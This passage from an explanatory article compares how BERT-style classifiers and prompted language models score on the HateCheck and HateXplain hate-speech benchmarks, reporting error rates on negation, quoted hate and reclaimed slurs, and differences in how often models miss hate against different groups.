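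(Another older model, DeBERTa, gave erratic results, with an AUC of 0.15 on one of its own datasets. That means it ranked most harmless posts above hateful ones, so something probably went wrong in training or scoring.)

Asking a language model directly whether a post is hateful worked much worse than the checklist. On HateCheck, the eight models that Girón and colleagues prompted this way had AUCs between 0.72 and 0.88, mostly well above those of BERT and RoBERTa. But on HateXplain they reached only 0.53 to 0.66, while a RoBERTa model trained on a different dataset got 0.73. A prompted model avoids the shortcuts in any one dataset, but it also gets no information about where annotators draw the line between offensive and hateful. The scoring method may also have lowered the results. The models wrote a justification before answering, which can push nearly all their probabilities close to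 0 or 1, and AUC depends on finer differences between posts.

### Which HateCheck tests became easier

HateCheck's separate tests show which errors have become less common. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) gives error rates for Llama 3, Mistral and Flan-T5, averaged over prompts with different definitions of hate speech. Llama 3 wrongly flagged 8% of neutral statements about a group and 37% of negated hate, compared with 79% and 87% for the first BERT model in the HateCheck paper. Prompted models seem much less likely to flag a statement just because it names a group, and they seem to handle negation better.

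The large language models handled counter-speech no better than that BERT model. Llama 3 flagged 94% of the posts that quote hate to condemn it, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%, compared with 73% for the BERT model. Llama 3 also flagged 71% of reclaimed slurs. Both kinds of post contain hateful words, so classifying them correctly depends on how the writer uses those words.

Newer models handle these cases far better. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran HateCheck on four inexpensive models from Chinese companies in September 2026. MiniMax M3.1 Flash seems to have been the weakest on quoted hate, flagging 27 of 173 such posts (16%). Its explanations acknowledged that the post was quoting someone but still described the quoted words as objectionable.

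The prompted models' overall scores were also high, with balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless posts) between 95.3% and 96.6%. Balanced accuracy works out to 56% and 57% for the two original BERT models, 69% for Perspective in 2020, and 94% for the RoBERTa model trained on all four rounds of human attacks. The prompted models now match that RoBERTa model, although their developers have not disclosed any training on those attacks. However, HateCheck has been public since 2020, so its posts may be in the prompted models' training data.

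Many of the remaining errors reflect differences in how hate speech is defined. All four models misclassified the same 26 posts, whereas independent errors would have produced only about three shared mistakes. Of these posts, 24 abuse an individual or a group that HateCheck does not count as protected. HateCheck labels them as not hateful, while the models apply a broader definition of hate speech. The prompt did not include HateCheck's definition.

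### The same sentence about a different group

Wang and Song mainly wanted to know whether the models treat all groups alike. They used 421 HateCheck templates that exist in identical form for all seven groups, 325 of them hateful. For each group $g$, they calculated how much more often a model errs on sentences about that group than on the same sentences about the other six:

$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \Big( e_{tg} - \frac{1}{6} \sum_{h \neq g} e_{th} \Big)$$

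where $T$ is the set of templates and $e_{tg}$ is 1 if the model gets template $t$ wrong for group $g$ and 0 otherwise. Because each comparison stays within one template, a group can't look worse just because its test posts are harder.

Two models missed hate against women more often than hate against other groups, Tencent's Hy4 Preview by 8.3 percentage points and DeepSeek Flash by 4.4. Hy4 missed 32 hateful posts about women, about 10% of the templates, compared with an average of under 2% for the other groups. The first BERT model in the HateCheck paper had a much more severe form of the same weakness.

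The models also had to explain their answers. When a template said that the writer can't stand "[group] like you", Hy4 called it hate speech if the group was trans people, but personal dislike of an individual if the group was women. Its explanations differed in this way for 22 of the 30 templates on which it missed hate speech against women but caught it against another group. Hy4's answers changed when only the group did, but its explanations alone can't establish why, because a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer.

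One possible remedy is to give the model a definition of hate speech. Wang and Song added HateCheck's, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, and ran the templates again. Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points, a change that could be chance. Its excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, too large a change to be chance. The definition covers national and ethnic origin but doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4's explanations gave this omission as the reason for passing posts it had caught before. HateCheck counts those posts as hateful, so following the definition closely made the model's score worse.
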